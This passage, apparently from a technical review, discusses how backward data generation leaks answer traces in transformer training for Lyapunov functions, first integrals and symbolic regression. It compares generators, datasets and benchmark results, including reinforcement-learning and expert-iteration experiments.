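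Choosing those vectors by the standard procedure, Gram–Schmidt orthogonalization, would create another leak because it produces vectors of length 1. It would divide (4y, −2x) by its length, √(4x² + 16y²), which is also the length of the gradient, ‖∇V‖. The factor 1/‖∇V‖ would then appear in the equations, and simplification would almost never remove it. A model could recognize (2x)² + (4y)² under the root, take 2x and 4y as the derivatives of V, and integrate them. Alfarano and colleagues note that this isn't trivial, but it is easier than discovering a Lyapunov function.

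Swapping derivatives avoids the problem because it introduces no roots or fractions, but the vectors also have to be varied enough. In *Discovering Lyapunov functions with transformers*, a 2023 forerunner of the main study, Alfarano, Charton and Hayat warn that simple vectors that don't cover every orthogonal direction would produce a narrow dataset and a model that generalizes poorly. For example, if the generator swapped only the first two derivatives, the third equation of every system would be −h₃² times the third derivative of V, with nothing added to disguise it.

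The sizes of the terms can also reveal where they came from. Squaring a polynomial doubles its degree and roughly squares its largest coefficients. Suppose h₁ = 7x² and g = 5y² in the running example. The first equation becomes

ẋ = −98x⁵ + 20y³.

If h and g always had similar degrees and coefficients, a model could learn that the largest term with the highest power comes from the gradient. It could then split 98x⁵ into the square 49x⁴ and the derivative 2x. For polynomial systems, the generator therefore limits the degree of each h to at most half the maximum degree of the g's, and its coefficients to about the square root of the g's coefficients. Squaring h then gives terms about the same size as those in the g's.

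Without the final expansion, the derivatives would be visible as separate factors. In the unexpanded example, 2x and 4y each appear in both equations, and a model could copy and integrate them. Expansion gives each polynomial a standard form, which also makes it easy to remove duplicate systems. Non-polynomial expressions have no such standard form, so simplification may leave more traces in them.

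These countermeasures address only the leaks the researchers thought of. Charton writes in his lecture slides, *Discovering global Lyapunov functions* (2024), that they took many steps to prevent leaks "but we have no guarantee".

### Which systems the generator can reach

Alfarano and colleagues argue that the construction doesn't restrict the systems in principle. At any point where the gradient isn't zero, f splits into a part along the gradient and a part orthogonal to it. If ∇V · f ≤ 0, the first part equals −h²∇V, where

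h² = −(∇V · f)/‖∇V‖²,

and swapped-derivative vectors can supply the second. McLachlan, Quispel and Robidoux, in *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems*, had already given an explicit formula of this kind. The vector that swaps the derivatives for variables i and j needs the multiplier

g = (fᵢ ∂V/∂xⱼ − fⱼ ∂V/∂xᵢ)/‖∇V‖².

The denominators in both formulas matter because the polynomial version of the generator draws only polynomials for h and g. For the system ẋ = −x³ − x and ẏ = −y, the function V = x² + y² is a valid answer, since it decreases at the rate 2x⁴ + 2x² + 2y². But when y is zero, the orthogonal vector (2y, −2x) contributes nothing to ẋ, so h₁² would have to equal (x² + 1)/2, which isn't the square of any polynomial. The generator therefore can't produce this system from x² + y², though it can from a longer function such as x⁴ + 2x² + 2y².

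By the same argument, a trace of the generator's steps remains after expansion. Whenever the polynomial generator starts from x² + y², the terms of ẋ without y add up to −2x times a perfect square. A model could learn to detect this pattern, which other systems with the same Lyapunov function need not have.

The generator also uses at most five orthogonal vectors in any system, even though a system with five variables has ten pairs of derivatives to swap. If V is the sum of the squares of the variables, some linear systems in which every variable affects every other need all ten vectors, one for each pair.

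Even among systems the generator can produce, the sampling may be badly skewed. The generator's 36 settings control properties such as the degree of V, the number of terms, the sizes of the coefficients and how often V mixes variables. The construction also makes terms in one equation depend on terms in another. In the expanded example, the term 4y² in the first equation came with −2xy in the second, whereas someone writing random equations would choose the two independently. Charton describes backward generation as "Out Of Distribution by design" and says a theory of these distributions is needed.

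### The forward generator

For small polynomial systems, forward generation is possible, with a solver that looks for a Lyapunov function that is a sum of squares.

The solver fixes the degree of V and treats the coefficients as unknowns. For the system at the start of this section, suppose it tries V = x² + cy². Then

−∇V · f = 4x² + 4(c − 2)xy + 8cy².

Each coefficient is linear in the unknown c, so finding values of c that make both V and this expression sums of squares is a convex optimization problem called a semidefinite program. Here any c between about 0.34 and 11.7 works. The backward generator recorded c = 2 for this system, but a solver could return another value, so the two generators can give different correct answers to the same problem.

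A later project, *SLyM* (Fu, Li and You, 2026), removes this arbitrary choice from the training data. It combines the data of Alfarano and colleagues with additional generated systems, but deletes the coefficients from the answers. The language model learns to output only the terms of V, here x² and y², and a separate optimization program finds the coefficients.

A sum of squares can also be zero away from the origin. For example, x² is zero at every point where x = 0. If such a function never increases along trajectories, it is a barrier function. A trajectory can't leave the region where the function is at or below its starting value, but that region may extend to infinity. To get a true Lyapunov function, the solver must also enforce that V is at least a small positive multiple of each variable's square. This condition excludes some systems that have valid Lyapunov functions.

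Forward generation is slow because most random polynomial systems are unstable, so most searches find nothing. The solver also needs much more time and memory as systems get larger. Alfarano and colleagues used 9,670 CPU hours to generate 300,000 systems with barrier functions, or almost two minutes each. Generating a million polynomial systems backward took 210 CPU hours, or less than a second each.

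More computing time would not let this solver label every stable polynomial system. The system

ẋ = −x + xy and ẏ = −y

is globally asymptotically stable, with the Lyapunov function log(1 + x²) + y², but it has no polynomial one. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) proves that it has no rational one either, meaning a ratio of two polynomials. The reason is that x can grow enormously before it shrinks. Starting from x = 1 and y = 10, x reaches about 810 by the time y has fallen to 1. For larger starting values of y the growth is exponential, and no polynomial or rational V could keep falling along all these trajectories.

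Ahmadi and Parrilo show further limits of sum-of-squares searches. Even for cubic systems in two variables, the lowest degree of a polynomial Lyapunov function can be arbitrarily high, and a search at a fixed degree can fail although such a function of that degree exists. They conjectured that stable systems whose terms all have the same degree always have a polynomial Lyapunov function, but *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field* (2026) gives a cubic counterexample in two variables.

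The polynomial version of the backward generator has these limits too. To allow comparison with existing solvers, it draws only sums of squares for V, and −∇V · f is then also a sum of squares. A sum-of-squares solver could therefore in principle solve every system it generates, given a high enough degree and enough time and memory. The polynomial data extends the forward data to larger systems, but only the non-polynomial version can go beyond sums of squares. Restricting the data this way creates an easier subproblem of the kind Yehuda and colleagues warned about.

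### The datasets

Alfarano and colleagues made four datasets for training and testing, and a smaller one for testing only. To make the FBarr and FLyap datasets, they wrote a Python solver similar to SOSTOOLS, the best-known software for sum-of-squares problems.

| Dataset | Generation | Contents | Equations | Systems | CPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPoly | Backward | Polynomial systems | 2–5 | 1,000,000 | 210 |
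| BNonPoly | Backward | Non-polynomial systems | 2–5 | 1,000,000 | 220 |
| FBarr | Forward | Polynomial systems with barrier functions | 2–3 | 300,000 | 9,670 |
| FLyap | Forward | Polynomial systems with Lyapunov functions | 2–3 | 100,000 | 4,620 |
| FSOSTOOLS | Forward | Polynomial systems that SOSTOOLS solves | 2–3 | 1,500 | not given |

They also made three test sets of random systems without known answers. Poly3 contains polynomial systems of two or three equations, Poly5 contains polynomial systems of two to five, and NonPoly contains non-polynomial systems of two or three. For each set they drew 100,000 systems and removed those that a standard calculation at the origin showed to be unstable. This left 65,215 systems in Poly3, 60,412 in Poly5 and 19,746 in NonPoly. Many of these may still be unstable, so the highest possible score is unknown.

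According to Charton's slides, high in-distribution accuracy on the backward datasets "proves nothing". The forward datasets allow a cross-generator test because their equations were written before anyone chose a V, so they cannot contain traces of the backward construction.

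## Lyapunov functions and first integrals: test results and repairs

Alfarano and colleagues trained a separate transformer on each of their four datasets and tested each one on systems from the other three. The table gives the percentage of systems for which at least one of 50 candidates passed the verifier.

| Training data | BPoly test | FLyap test | FBarr test | FSOSTOOLS test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
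| BPoly (backward, polynomial) | 100 | 73 | 35 | 54 |
| BNonPoly (backward, non-polynomial) | – | 75 | 24 | – |
| FLyap (forward, Lyapunov) | 10 | 88 | 28 | 53 |
| FBarr (forward, barrier) | 15 | 93 | 98 | 80 |

The drop from 100% to 73% is much smaller than the drop in integration, where a backward-trained model fell from 99.7% to 27.5%. The BNonPoly model scored 87% on its own kind of system and 75% on FLyap, although it was trained on non-polynomial systems and FLyap contains only polynomial ones. Alfarano and colleagues describe BNonPoly as their most diverse training set.

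Accuracy on barrier systems was far lower, but the backward generator is probably not the cause. The FLyap model, which was trained on forward data, scored only 28% on FBarr, whose data came from the same kind of solver. The task differs between these two datasets. A system with a barrier function such as x² may have no Lyapunov function, and a model that has only seen Lyapunov functions is unlikely to propose x².

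Forward-trained models solved only 10% to 15% of BPoly. Their training systems had two or three equations, while half of the systems in BPoly have four or five. If the models failed on all the larger systems, they solved 20% to 30% of the smaller ones. The researchers' own sum-of-squares solver, findlyap, also solved 15% of BPoly.

### Does the model undo its generator?

Alfarano and colleagues infer from the 73% and 75% accuracies that their models have not learned to invert the generator. They argue that accuracy on the forward sets would otherwise be close to zero.

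But a model that inverts the generator need not fail so badly. Any system for which V never increases can be split into the two parts that the generator adds together, although the polynomial version can't always supply the multipliers. A rule that undoes the construction would therefore work on any forward system that has the generator's form. The verifier also accepts any valid function, and a simple one like x² + 2y² may work for many small systems. Checking the same 50 simple functions against every system in FLyap would show how many can be solved by guessing alone, but the paper reports no such baseline.

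One of the published answers is better evidence for the researchers' view. The system is

ẋ = 2y² and ẏ = −10y.

No polynomial that simply adds a function of x to a function of y can be a Lyapunov function here. The x part would have to grow in both directions, so its slope would increase without limit as x increased. At y = 1, where x always rises at a rate of 2, V would eventually increase. The model instead proposed

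V = 10x² + 2xy² + 3y⁴ + 6y².

The first term changes at the rate 40xy², and the second contributes −40xy², which cancels it. The remaining terms, −116y⁴ − 120y², are never positive.

The polynomial generator could not have produced this system from this V. In its systems, V falls at the rate (h₁ ∂V/∂x)² + (h₂ ∂V/∂y)², where h₁ and h₂ are polynomials. Both derivatives of this V contain x, and the highest powers of x in two squares can't cancel, so the rate would have to contain x, but here it does not. A model that only reversed the polynomial generator's steps would therefore not have given this answer. This is only one example, though, and the paper does not say whether the model had also trained on other data.

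### Random systems

The random systems in Poly3 (two or three equations) and Poly5 (two to five) are a harder test because no solver has selected them. The percentages below are low partly because many of these systems are unstable. The smaller models have six layers instead of eight.

| Method or training data | Poly3 | Poly5 |
|---|---|---|
| findlyap | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| LyzNet, the best neural-network tool tested | 4.3 | 2.1 |
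| FBarr | 11.7 | 8.0 |
| BPoly + 300 barrier systems | 11.8 | 10.1 |
| Smaller model: BPoly alone | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Smaller model: BPoly + 0.01% barrier systems | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Smaller model: BPoly + 0.1% barrier systems | 9.2 | 6.4 |
| Smaller model: BPoly + 0.1% Lyapunov systems | 2.9 | 1.7 |

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that backward training alone teaches a general method. The FBarr model's results show that at least 11.7% of Poly3 is solvable, yet the smaller BPoly model found functions for only 2.3%. BPoly solved 70% of FLyap, so a good score on systems selected by a solver is weak evidence of how a model will do on random ones. Alfarano and colleagues don't report how the larger model does on random systems when trained without forward examples.

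Backward training also seems to teach more than inversion. Adding 0.1% forward examples, or 1,000 systems in a million, raised the smaller model's score fourfold, and 1,000 systems are probably too few to teach the task from nothing. Perhaps the model learns useful things from backward data, such as which terms can cancel one another, but needs some forward examples before it applies them to other kinds of systems. Training on the 1,000 forward systems alone would test this.

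The stricter condition behind FLyap may explain why barrier systems help so much on random systems while Lyapunov systems hardly help at all. It rules out functions that are very flat near the origin, such as x⁴ + y⁴, and so may exclude kinds of system that random sampling often produces.

Forward data alone did as well as the mixture on Poly3, which suggests a million backward systems add little once forward systems are plentiful. The mixture did better on Poly5, where some systems are larger than any in FBarr. It also takes far less compute to generate, since 300 barrier systems need only about ten CPU hours.

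A model trained on BPoly, BNonPoly and 300 barrier systems found Lyapunov functions for 12.7% of random non-polynomial systems. That figure relies on a numerical search for violations, and the SMT solver confirmed functions for only 8.3% of the systems. Most of the difference came from timeouts, but when given two hours per function on a sample of discovered functions, the solver rejected 2.0% as wrong.

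A non-polynomial model also rediscovered a known result. For ẋ = −x + xy and ẏ = −y, the stable system with no polynomial Lyapunov function, one of the model's 100 candidates was log(1 + 5x²) + y². The generator's building blocks include log(1 + u²), so this term had appeared in training, but the model still had to match it to the system.

### Adding a few forward examples

The idea of mixing in a few examples from the target distribution comes from research on multiplication. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to multiply numbers of up to five digits by numbers of up to three. The models were nearly perfect on these problems but scored 0% when the longer number had six digits. The researchers then used a method they call train set priming. They replaced 50 of the 5,000 long operands in the training set with 35-digit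 numbers, and accuracy on 35-digit problems rose to almost 100%.

In ordinary fine-tuning, a model first learns the short problems and then trains only on long ones. This needed 1,000 long numbers to reach similar accuracy, and the model lost its ability to multiply short ones. Priming needed at least 25, and the number grew slowly with the size of the training set: 30 for a thousand training numbers, 70 for ten thousand and 100 for a hundred thousand. But the model trained on each of the 50 numbers about 1,500 times, with fresh three-digit multipliers, so it had far more than 50 distinct problems.

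Priming worked only for the lengths it covered. A model primed with 35-digit numbers could not multiply 20-digit ones, and one primed with even lengths failed on odd lengths. A model primed with 500 numbers spread over all lengths from 6 to 35 exceeded 95% accuracy at every length. Jelassi and colleagues left open whether the method would work for symbolic mathematics.

Alfarano and colleagues added forward systems to the million systems in BPoly. The table shows the resulting accuracy on the two forward test sets.

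| Systems added | Number | FLyap test | FBarr test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73 | 35 |
| Barrier | 30 | 75 | 61 |
| Barrier | 300 | 83 | 89 |
| Barrier | 3,000 | 85 | 93 |
| Barrier | 30,000 | 89 | 95 |
| Lyapunov | 10 | 75 | 25 |
| Lyapunov | 100 | 82 | 29 |
| Lyapunov | 1,000 | 83 | 37 |
| Lyapunov | 10,000 | 86 | 38 |

Adding 300 barrier systems, 0.03% of the training set, raised accuracy on FBarr from 35% to 89%. It also raised accuracy on FLyap by ten points, so the benefit spread to a related kind of problem, unlike in multiplication. But adding even 10,000 Lyapunov systems left accuracy on FBarr at 38%. The fall from 35% to 25% after adding ten systems is probably variation between training runs. If so, differences of a few points elsewhere in the table are not reliable either.

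The mixture with 300 barrier systems also scored 84% on FSOSTOOLS, up from 54% for BPoly alone. For comparison, 25 first-year master's students in mathematics, each given three of these systems and half an hour, solved 9.3%.

### Several systems for each answer

The backward generator normally makes up to five systems from each Lyapunov function. Alfarano and colleagues varied this maximum while keeping the total at a million systems.

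| Maximum systems per function | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on BPoly (%) | 95 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Accuracy on FLyap (%) | 58 | 73 | 75 | 76 | 70 | 68 |

Training on five systems per Lyapunov function V instead of one raised accuracy on FLyap by 15 points without any forward data. Across systems that share a function, the parts that come from the random multipliers change while the answer stays the same. A model that relied on those parts would often be wrong, so training favours the features that depend on V.

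Raising the maximum number of systems per function reduces the number of different functions in the data. At a maximum of 100, there are about 20,000 different functions if the generator draws the number of systems per function evenly, yet the model did ten points better than one trained on a million different functions. For this task, seeing several systems with the same function helped more than seeing more functions.

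The repeats might inflate accuracy on BPoly itself. Fu and colleagues, who built SLyM, describe the train-test split as "instance-level", which means a test system can share its Lyapunov function with training systems. The effect must be small, because accuracy was already 95% with one system per function.

### Training without given answers

Cross-entropy training needs a correct answer for every problem, which is why researchers turned to backward generation in the first place. With a verifier, a model can instead learn by reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards correct answers among the model's own attempts. The weights move in the direction of the average of

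R(x, y) ∇ log r(y|x),

where y is an answer the model has sampled for problem x, r(y|x) is the probability it gave that answer, R is the reward from the verifier, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The formula contains no reference answer. The problems can therefore come from anywhere, including the distribution that matters to the user, and can't contain traces of a generator that started from the answer. Any valid answer earns the reward, so the model doesn't have to match a generator's arbitrary choice among them.

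The drawback is that the model learns only if some of its own attempts succeed. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, 50 attempts include a correct one only about 0.5% of the time, and the model learns almost nothing. Training first on generated pairs can raise that chance. Many random systems are also unstable, so no attempt to find a Lyapunov function for them can earn a reward.

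Alfarano and colleagues used a simpler form of the idea, expert iteration. They collected functions that their model had found for random systems and that the verifier had accepted, added them to the training data and continued training. They then tested the model on newly generated random systems.

| Verified answers added | FBarr test | FLyap test | Poly3 | Poly5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93 | 84 | 11.7 | 9.6 |
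| 50 | 92 | 84 | 12.4 | 10.1 |
| 1,000 | 92 | 84 | 13.5 | 11.9 |
| 2,000 | 89 | 79 | 13.5 | 11.9 |
| 5,000 | 85 | 72 | 13.5 | 11.9 |

With 1,000 verified answers, the model found functions for 15% more Poly3 systems than before (13.5% against 11.7%) and 24% more Poly5 systems. Adding more answers brought no further improvement on random systems and reduced accuracy on the forward sets. This is unsurprising, because the model could already find every added answer within 50 guesses. Training on these answers reinforces the kinds of function it already proposes but can't introduce new kinds. Retraining from scratch with 2,000 verified answers in the training data helped less, giving 12.1% on Poly3 and 10.0% on Poly5.

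A model can also be trained entirely without answer pairs. In *Analytical Lyapunov Function Discovery*, Zou, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer from scratch by RL against a falsifier, a program that looks for points where a candidate function breaks the Lyapunov conditions. They also tested the model that Alfarano and colleagues had trained on generated pairs, and it solved only the benchmarks that were globally stable and had few variables. In *A constrained symbolic regression approach for Lyapunov function discovery*, Mitrai and Tang (2026) searched over formulas using checks instead of a trained model.

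### FISolver: first integrals

A first integral is a quantity that stays constant along every trajectory. For ẋ = y and ẏ = −x, which describe a mass on a spring, x² + y² is one, because it changes at the rate 2xy − 2xy = 0. If V also depends directly on time, the condition is

∂V/∂t + ∇V · f = 0.

This is like the Lyapunov condition with an equals sign, except that V no longer has to be positive.

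The equals sign makes backward generation simpler. In the two-variable systems that FISolver handles, the generator can draw V and the equation for ẋ, then solve for the other equation:

ẏ = −(∂V/∂t + ẋ ∂V/∂x) / (∂V/∂y).

The generator can also draw two first integrals and solve for both equations. Zhong and colleagues prove that the functions it starts from are always first integrals of the finished system. They discard systems in which either variable changes independently of the other, since these are too easy.

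The division may leak part of the answer. With V = x² + y³ and ẋ = x + y, the result is

ẏ = −2x(x + y)/(3y²).

The denominator is ∂V/∂y, so a model could copy 3y² and integrate it to get y³. Alfarano and colleagues had chosen their orthogonal vectors to avoid leaving a similar clue. Multiplying both equations by 3y² would remove the denominator but keep x² + y³ as a first integral, so it would be easy to test whether a model relies on the denominator. Zhong and colleagues report no such test.

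They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small language model for mathematics, on 400,000 generated pairs in which each first integral had at most six operators. They then trained some versions further with GRPO, the RL method. A verified answer received a reward of 100. In versions with partial credit, a well-formed but wrong answer received 50e^(−0.1L), where L is the fewest symbol insertions, deletions or replacements needed to reach the nearest reference answer. An answer one edit away received about 45, and an answer ten edits away received about 18.

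Both test sets came from the backward generator. "Hard" contains systems with time dependence and nonlinear operators. The table gives percent accuracy.

| Model | Normal, beam 5 | Hard, beam 5 | Normal, beam 70 | Hard, beam 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 12.9 | 2.4 | – | – |
| Fine-tuned on generated pairs | 43.2 | 26.1 | 72.7 | 62.2 |
| RL on normal systems, partial credit | 49.0 | 31.0 | 74.2 | 61.5 |
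| RL on normal systems, no partial credit | 45.1 | 29.3 | 49.5 | 59.9 |
| RL on hard systems, partial credit | 41.8 | 33.5 | 74.7 | 63.7 |
| RL on hard systems, no partial credit | 37.0 | 26.0 | 71.1 | 63.3 |

Most of the improvement came from the generated pairs. RL added at most 7.4 points with five guesses and at most 2.0 with 70. It mainly moved correct guesses higher in the list, and did little for systems on which none of the fine-tuned model's 70 guesses was correct.

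Without partial credit, RL on normal systems cut accuracy at beam size 70 from 72.7% to 49.5%. Increasing the number of guesses from 5 to 70 then raised accuracy by only four points, compared with almost 30 before RL. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the model's outputs had narrowed to a small set of expressions, so the extra guesses were near-copies of one another. Partial credit prevented this, but it requires a reference answer, so this version of RL still depends on generated pairs. Partial credit also rewards wrong answers for resembling the generator's choice, although any multiple or power of a first integral is just as valid.

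A verifier for first integrals also needs to reject constants. The number 3, for example, never changes along a trajectory, so it satisfies the equation, and a model could earn the full reward by always answering with a constant. FISolver gives no reward to answers that contain fewer than two variables.

On the hard set, Mathematica solved 23.3%, compared with 63.7% for the best version of FISolver. As in integration, these problems favour the trained model because the generator hides short answers in long equations. One published example is

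ẋ = (xy + 2y)/(2tx² + 4tx + ty) and ẏ = (−2x²y − 4xy)/(2tx² + 4tx + ty).

Dividing the second equation by the first gives dy/dx = −2x, so x² + y is a first integral. Mathematica's solver also had a different aim, since it tries to solve the whole system, while FISolver needs only one conserved quantity. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a general-purpose language model from 2025, solved 42.8% with one attempt, more than any version of FISolver solved with five.

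The only test on forward data used equations of the form

ẍ = (Ax + Bt + C)/(Dx + Et + F),

which Zhong and colleagues solved with InSyDE, a specialised program. The first integrals often have dozens of operators, and the model trained on short ones did poorly. To make more suitable data, the researchers trained another language model on about 2,000 of InSyDE's answers and had it write similar expressions. They then built a system around each expression with the backward generator. Mistakes by the language model could not produce wrong labels, because it supplied only the answers.

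A solver trained on about 340,000 of these pairs reached 28.4% on the forward test set. Adding 7,000 of InSyDE's own solutions, or 2% of the data, raised this to 35.4%. The gain was much smaller than the one from adding 300 barrier systems in the Lyapunov experiments. The synthetic pairs already drew on InSyDE's answers, so the forward examples had less to add, and they could not by themselves make long expressions easy for the solver to write. InSyDE's two faster search strategies solved 9.8% and 22.6%. Its slowest strategy scores 100% because it was used to select the test problems.

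### SLyM: choosing terms and fitting coefficients

SLyM searches for Lyapunov functions with a fine-tuned version of the two-billion-parameter language model Qwen3.5-2B. The model proposes up to 50 sets of terms for each system, and an optimizer fits their coefficients at 2,000 sampled points. If every proposal fails, a local search adds, removes or swaps terms one at a time.

Fu and colleagues also used this search to improve the training data. They trained the model on 30,000 known pairs, ran it on new systems, and searched for terms wherever its proposals failed. They then added the 820 successful sets of terms to the data, ten copies of each, and trained again. These examples came from systems on which the model had failed, whereas expert iteration on Lyapunov functions had reused only answers the model could already find.

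The researchers compared SLyM with other methods on 600 systems generated by following the procedures of Alfarano and colleagues, and on 109 systems from published work on control. Each method had 300 seconds per system. The table shows how many systems each method solved.

| Method | Generated, polynomial (400) | Generated, non-polynomial (200) | Published (109) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLyM | 218 | 108 | 92 |
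| Transformer of Alfarano and colleagues | 81 | 60 | 41 |
| The same transformer, coefficients refitted | 176 | 87 | 59 |
| SOSTOOLS | 174 | – | 68 |
| findlyap | 92 | – | 51 |

Refitting the coefficients raised the older transformer's total on generated systems from 141 to 263, so in many of its failures the transformer had found suitable terms but given them the wrong coefficients. The integration models had the same weakness.

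The comparison with SOSTOOLS is less favourable to the transformer than the 2024 results, in which models found functions for about ten times as many random systems as findlyap. Here findlyap solved slightly more polynomial systems than the transformer, and SOSTOOLS solved more than twice as many. The two studies measured different things, however. Fu and colleagues require the conditions to hold only in a bounded region, while the transformer learned to find functions that work everywhere. One of the published systems is

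ẋ = y and ẏ = −x + x³/3 − y,

which has no global Lyapunov function, because trajectories that start far enough from the origin can escape to infinity. SLyM's answer, x² + xy + y², is valid within a disc around the origin.

The published systems did not come from a generator, so results on them show how much of the benefit of generated training data carries over. Before any fine-tuning, the language model solved 126 of the 600 generated systems when it proposed terms and the optimizer fitted the coefficients. Training on the known pairs raised this to 297. On the published systems, the same training raised the total only from 78 to 85. There was less room to improve on these, and the language model may have seen some of them in its original training data. But it did not depend on their exact form, since SLyM solved 90 of them after Fu and colleagues reordered and rescaled the variables, compared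 with 91 in a matched run without the changes.

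## Recovering formulas and programs from their outputs

In symbolic regression, a model receives only a table of numbers and has to find the formula that produced them. Program synthesis from examples is the same task for code. The model receives some inputs and the outputs that an unknown program returned, and has to write the program. Running a formula or program is easy, but *MOSAIC-SR* (2026) notes that exact symbolic regression is computationally hard in general. Researchers therefore nearly always generate training data for both tasks backward, by drawing a random formula or program and running it to make the problem.

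### One formula and one program

Suppose the generator draws x² + x and evaluates it at 1, 2 and 3. The model receives the pairs (1, 2), (2, 6) and (3, 12) and has to write the formula in prefix notation, as + × x x x. Other formulas also fit these points, such as x² + x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3). By the probability argument at the start, an ideal model would weight every matching formula by how often the generator draws it, so it would favor x² + x over the longer formula only if the generator draws x² + x more often.

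For programs, a standard test case is Karel, a teaching language that steers a robot around a grid of walls and markers. The generator might sample the program "while the way ahead is clear, move; then put down a marker". If the robot starts at the left end of an empty five-cell corridor, it finishes at the right end, on top of a marker. The model receives the before and after grids and has to write the program. "Move four times, then put down a marker" also fits this example, but it fails in a seven-cell corridor. Researchers therefore give the model several examples and hold out another to check its program.

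The choice of inputs can reveal information about a formula, even though the numbers contain no algebra to copy. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) describes generators that choose inputs to suit the program. A formula containing log(x) is defined only for positive x, so a table without negative inputs suggests a logarithm or a square root.

### Moving the range of the inputs

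NeSymReS was trained on formulas generated with Lample and Charton's random-tree method. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) describes it as the first large pre-trained transformer for symbolic regression. In *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression*, Voigt, Kahlmeyer and colleagues (2025) tested NeSymReS alongside three other transformers (E2E, TF4SR and SymFormer) and TPSR, which uses E2E to guide a search. For comparison, they also ran PySR, a search program with no pre-training.

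They sampled 255 points from each of 144 known formulas, mostly from physics, in three ways. The inputs came from a model's whole training range, from a smaller box inside that range, or from a box that didn't overlap it. NeSymReS, for example, was trained on inputs from −10 to 10. A formula counts as recovered if the difference or ratio between the model's answer and the true formula simplifies to a constant. The table gives the percentage recovered.

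| Method | Training range | Smaller box inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeSymReS | 31 | 24 | 4 |
| SymFormer | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| TF4SR | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| E2E | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TPSR (E2E with search) | 35 | 32 | 6 |
| PySR (search) | 45 | 44 | 40 |
| Exhaustive search of short formulas | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Polynomial regression | 13 | 13 | 13 |

PySR lost only five points outside the range, so the data there are not inherently much harder. TPSR did far worse on those data than trying every short formula, which suggests that E2E was misdirecting TPSR's search.

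Some of the low scores have other causes. SymFormer was trained only on formulas with up to two variables and NeSymReS on up to three, while the test formulas have as many as ten. On the two-variable formulas alone, NeSymReS still fell from 64% to 18% and SymFormer from 52% to 0%. TF4SR was trained on points bunched near zero, while the test points were evenly spread, so even the first column is out of distribution for it.

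The input range matters because the same formula can have a very different graph on different ranges. Between −5 and 5, the graph of x² is a deep U. Between 100 and 110, it rises by 2,100 and stays within 25 of a straight line. A model that has learned to associate the U with x² has little evidence it can use in the second case, although the numbers are still enough for a search program to identify the formula.

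### Small changes to one problem

Voigt and colleagues examined this more closely on the single formula y = x², with 50 trials for each change to the data. When they shifted the inputs, all the transformers soon failed. NeSymReS and SymFormer were just as sensitive to rescaling, but TF4SR tolerated some rescaling. Crowding the points toward the lower end of the range harmed NeSymReS and SymFormer less. Even slight noise in the outputs stopped nearly every model from finding x², although the training data for NeSymReS, E2E and SymFormer had included small amounts of noise.

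An obvious fix is to standardize the inputs by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, which puts every range on the same scale. Voigt and colleagues trained their own transformers to test this. Without standardization, the model recovered 35% of formulas inside its training range and 9% outside it. With standardization, it recovered 23% in both cases, so the dependence on the range disappeared, but recovery inside the training range fell by 12 points.

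The formulas still recovered outside the training range were mostly products, quotients and powers. Those with sines, cosines or more complicated fractions often were not. If x = σz + μ, where z is the standardized input, x² is still a quadratic in z. But sin(x) becomes sin(σz + μ), which completes about 32 full waves over a range 200 wide, compared with three over the training range, so the curves look different even though standardization makes the two ranges equally wide.

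### Close fits with the wrong formula

The usual measure of fit is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the data's average. E2E had the best fit of the four pure transformers on new points from the sampled range, with an average R² of 0.56, but it recovered no formulas. Its formulas have about 20 operators on average and many constants, which a numerical optimizer then adjusts to fit the data.

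To see how much the form of these formulas contributed, Voigt and colleagues took the formula E2E produced for a single two-variable physics problem, kept its structure, and refitted its 12 constants to each of the other two-variable problems in the set. The average R² was 0.989, compared with 0.996 for a cubic polynomial with ten constants. Because the same structure fits so many different laws, it can't be used to identify which law produced the data. With three or four variables, the reused structures fitted less well (0.736 and 0.679), and quadratic polynomials fitted much better.

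The difference matters as soon as someone uses the formula elsewhere. The force on a charge q in an electric field E is qE. From data outside its training range, E2E returned

1.02qE + 0.014q − 0.039E,

which is accurate near the data but predicts a force on the charge even when there is no field. Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026), in *ERBench*, a benchmark for equation recovery, give a similar example with a polynomial fitted to the first 35 minutes of an object's cooling. It matches those minutes closely, then predicts that the object will become colder than the room.

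Recovery is a stricter test, but it is occasionally unfair. Kahlmeyer and colleagues point out that slight noise makes x² and x² + log(x) indistinguishable at large x. At x = 100, the logarithm adds 4.6 to 10,000. No method could reliably recover the second formula from such data, however well it had learned the task.

### Which formulas to train on

Changing the training formulas had a larger effect than standardizing the inputs. The 35% recovery rate came from a model trained on a systematic list of short formulas, with only one version of each function. When Voigt and colleagues replaced the list with formulas from random trees, recovery fell to 3%, and the model's answers grew from about six operators to eleven. Random sampling can miss short formulas and produce the same function many times in different forms. NeSymReS was also trained on formulas from random trees, but its developers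 simplified them first, which may explain why it did much better.

Recovery also improved with more training formulas. As the training set grew from one million to 16 million, the share recovered from a set of 119 physics formulas rose from 34% to 50%, with inputs inside the training range. About half of the 119 were in the training data, and they made up 82.6% of the formulas the model recovered. Voigt and colleagues attribute these successes to memorization, but the training list consists of short formulas, which every method recovers more easily. On generated formulas, their largest model recovered 15% of those it had trained on and 13% of those it hadn't. Training on a formula made little difference there, so much of the 82.6% may be due to the formulas' short length.

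### Evening out the Karel data

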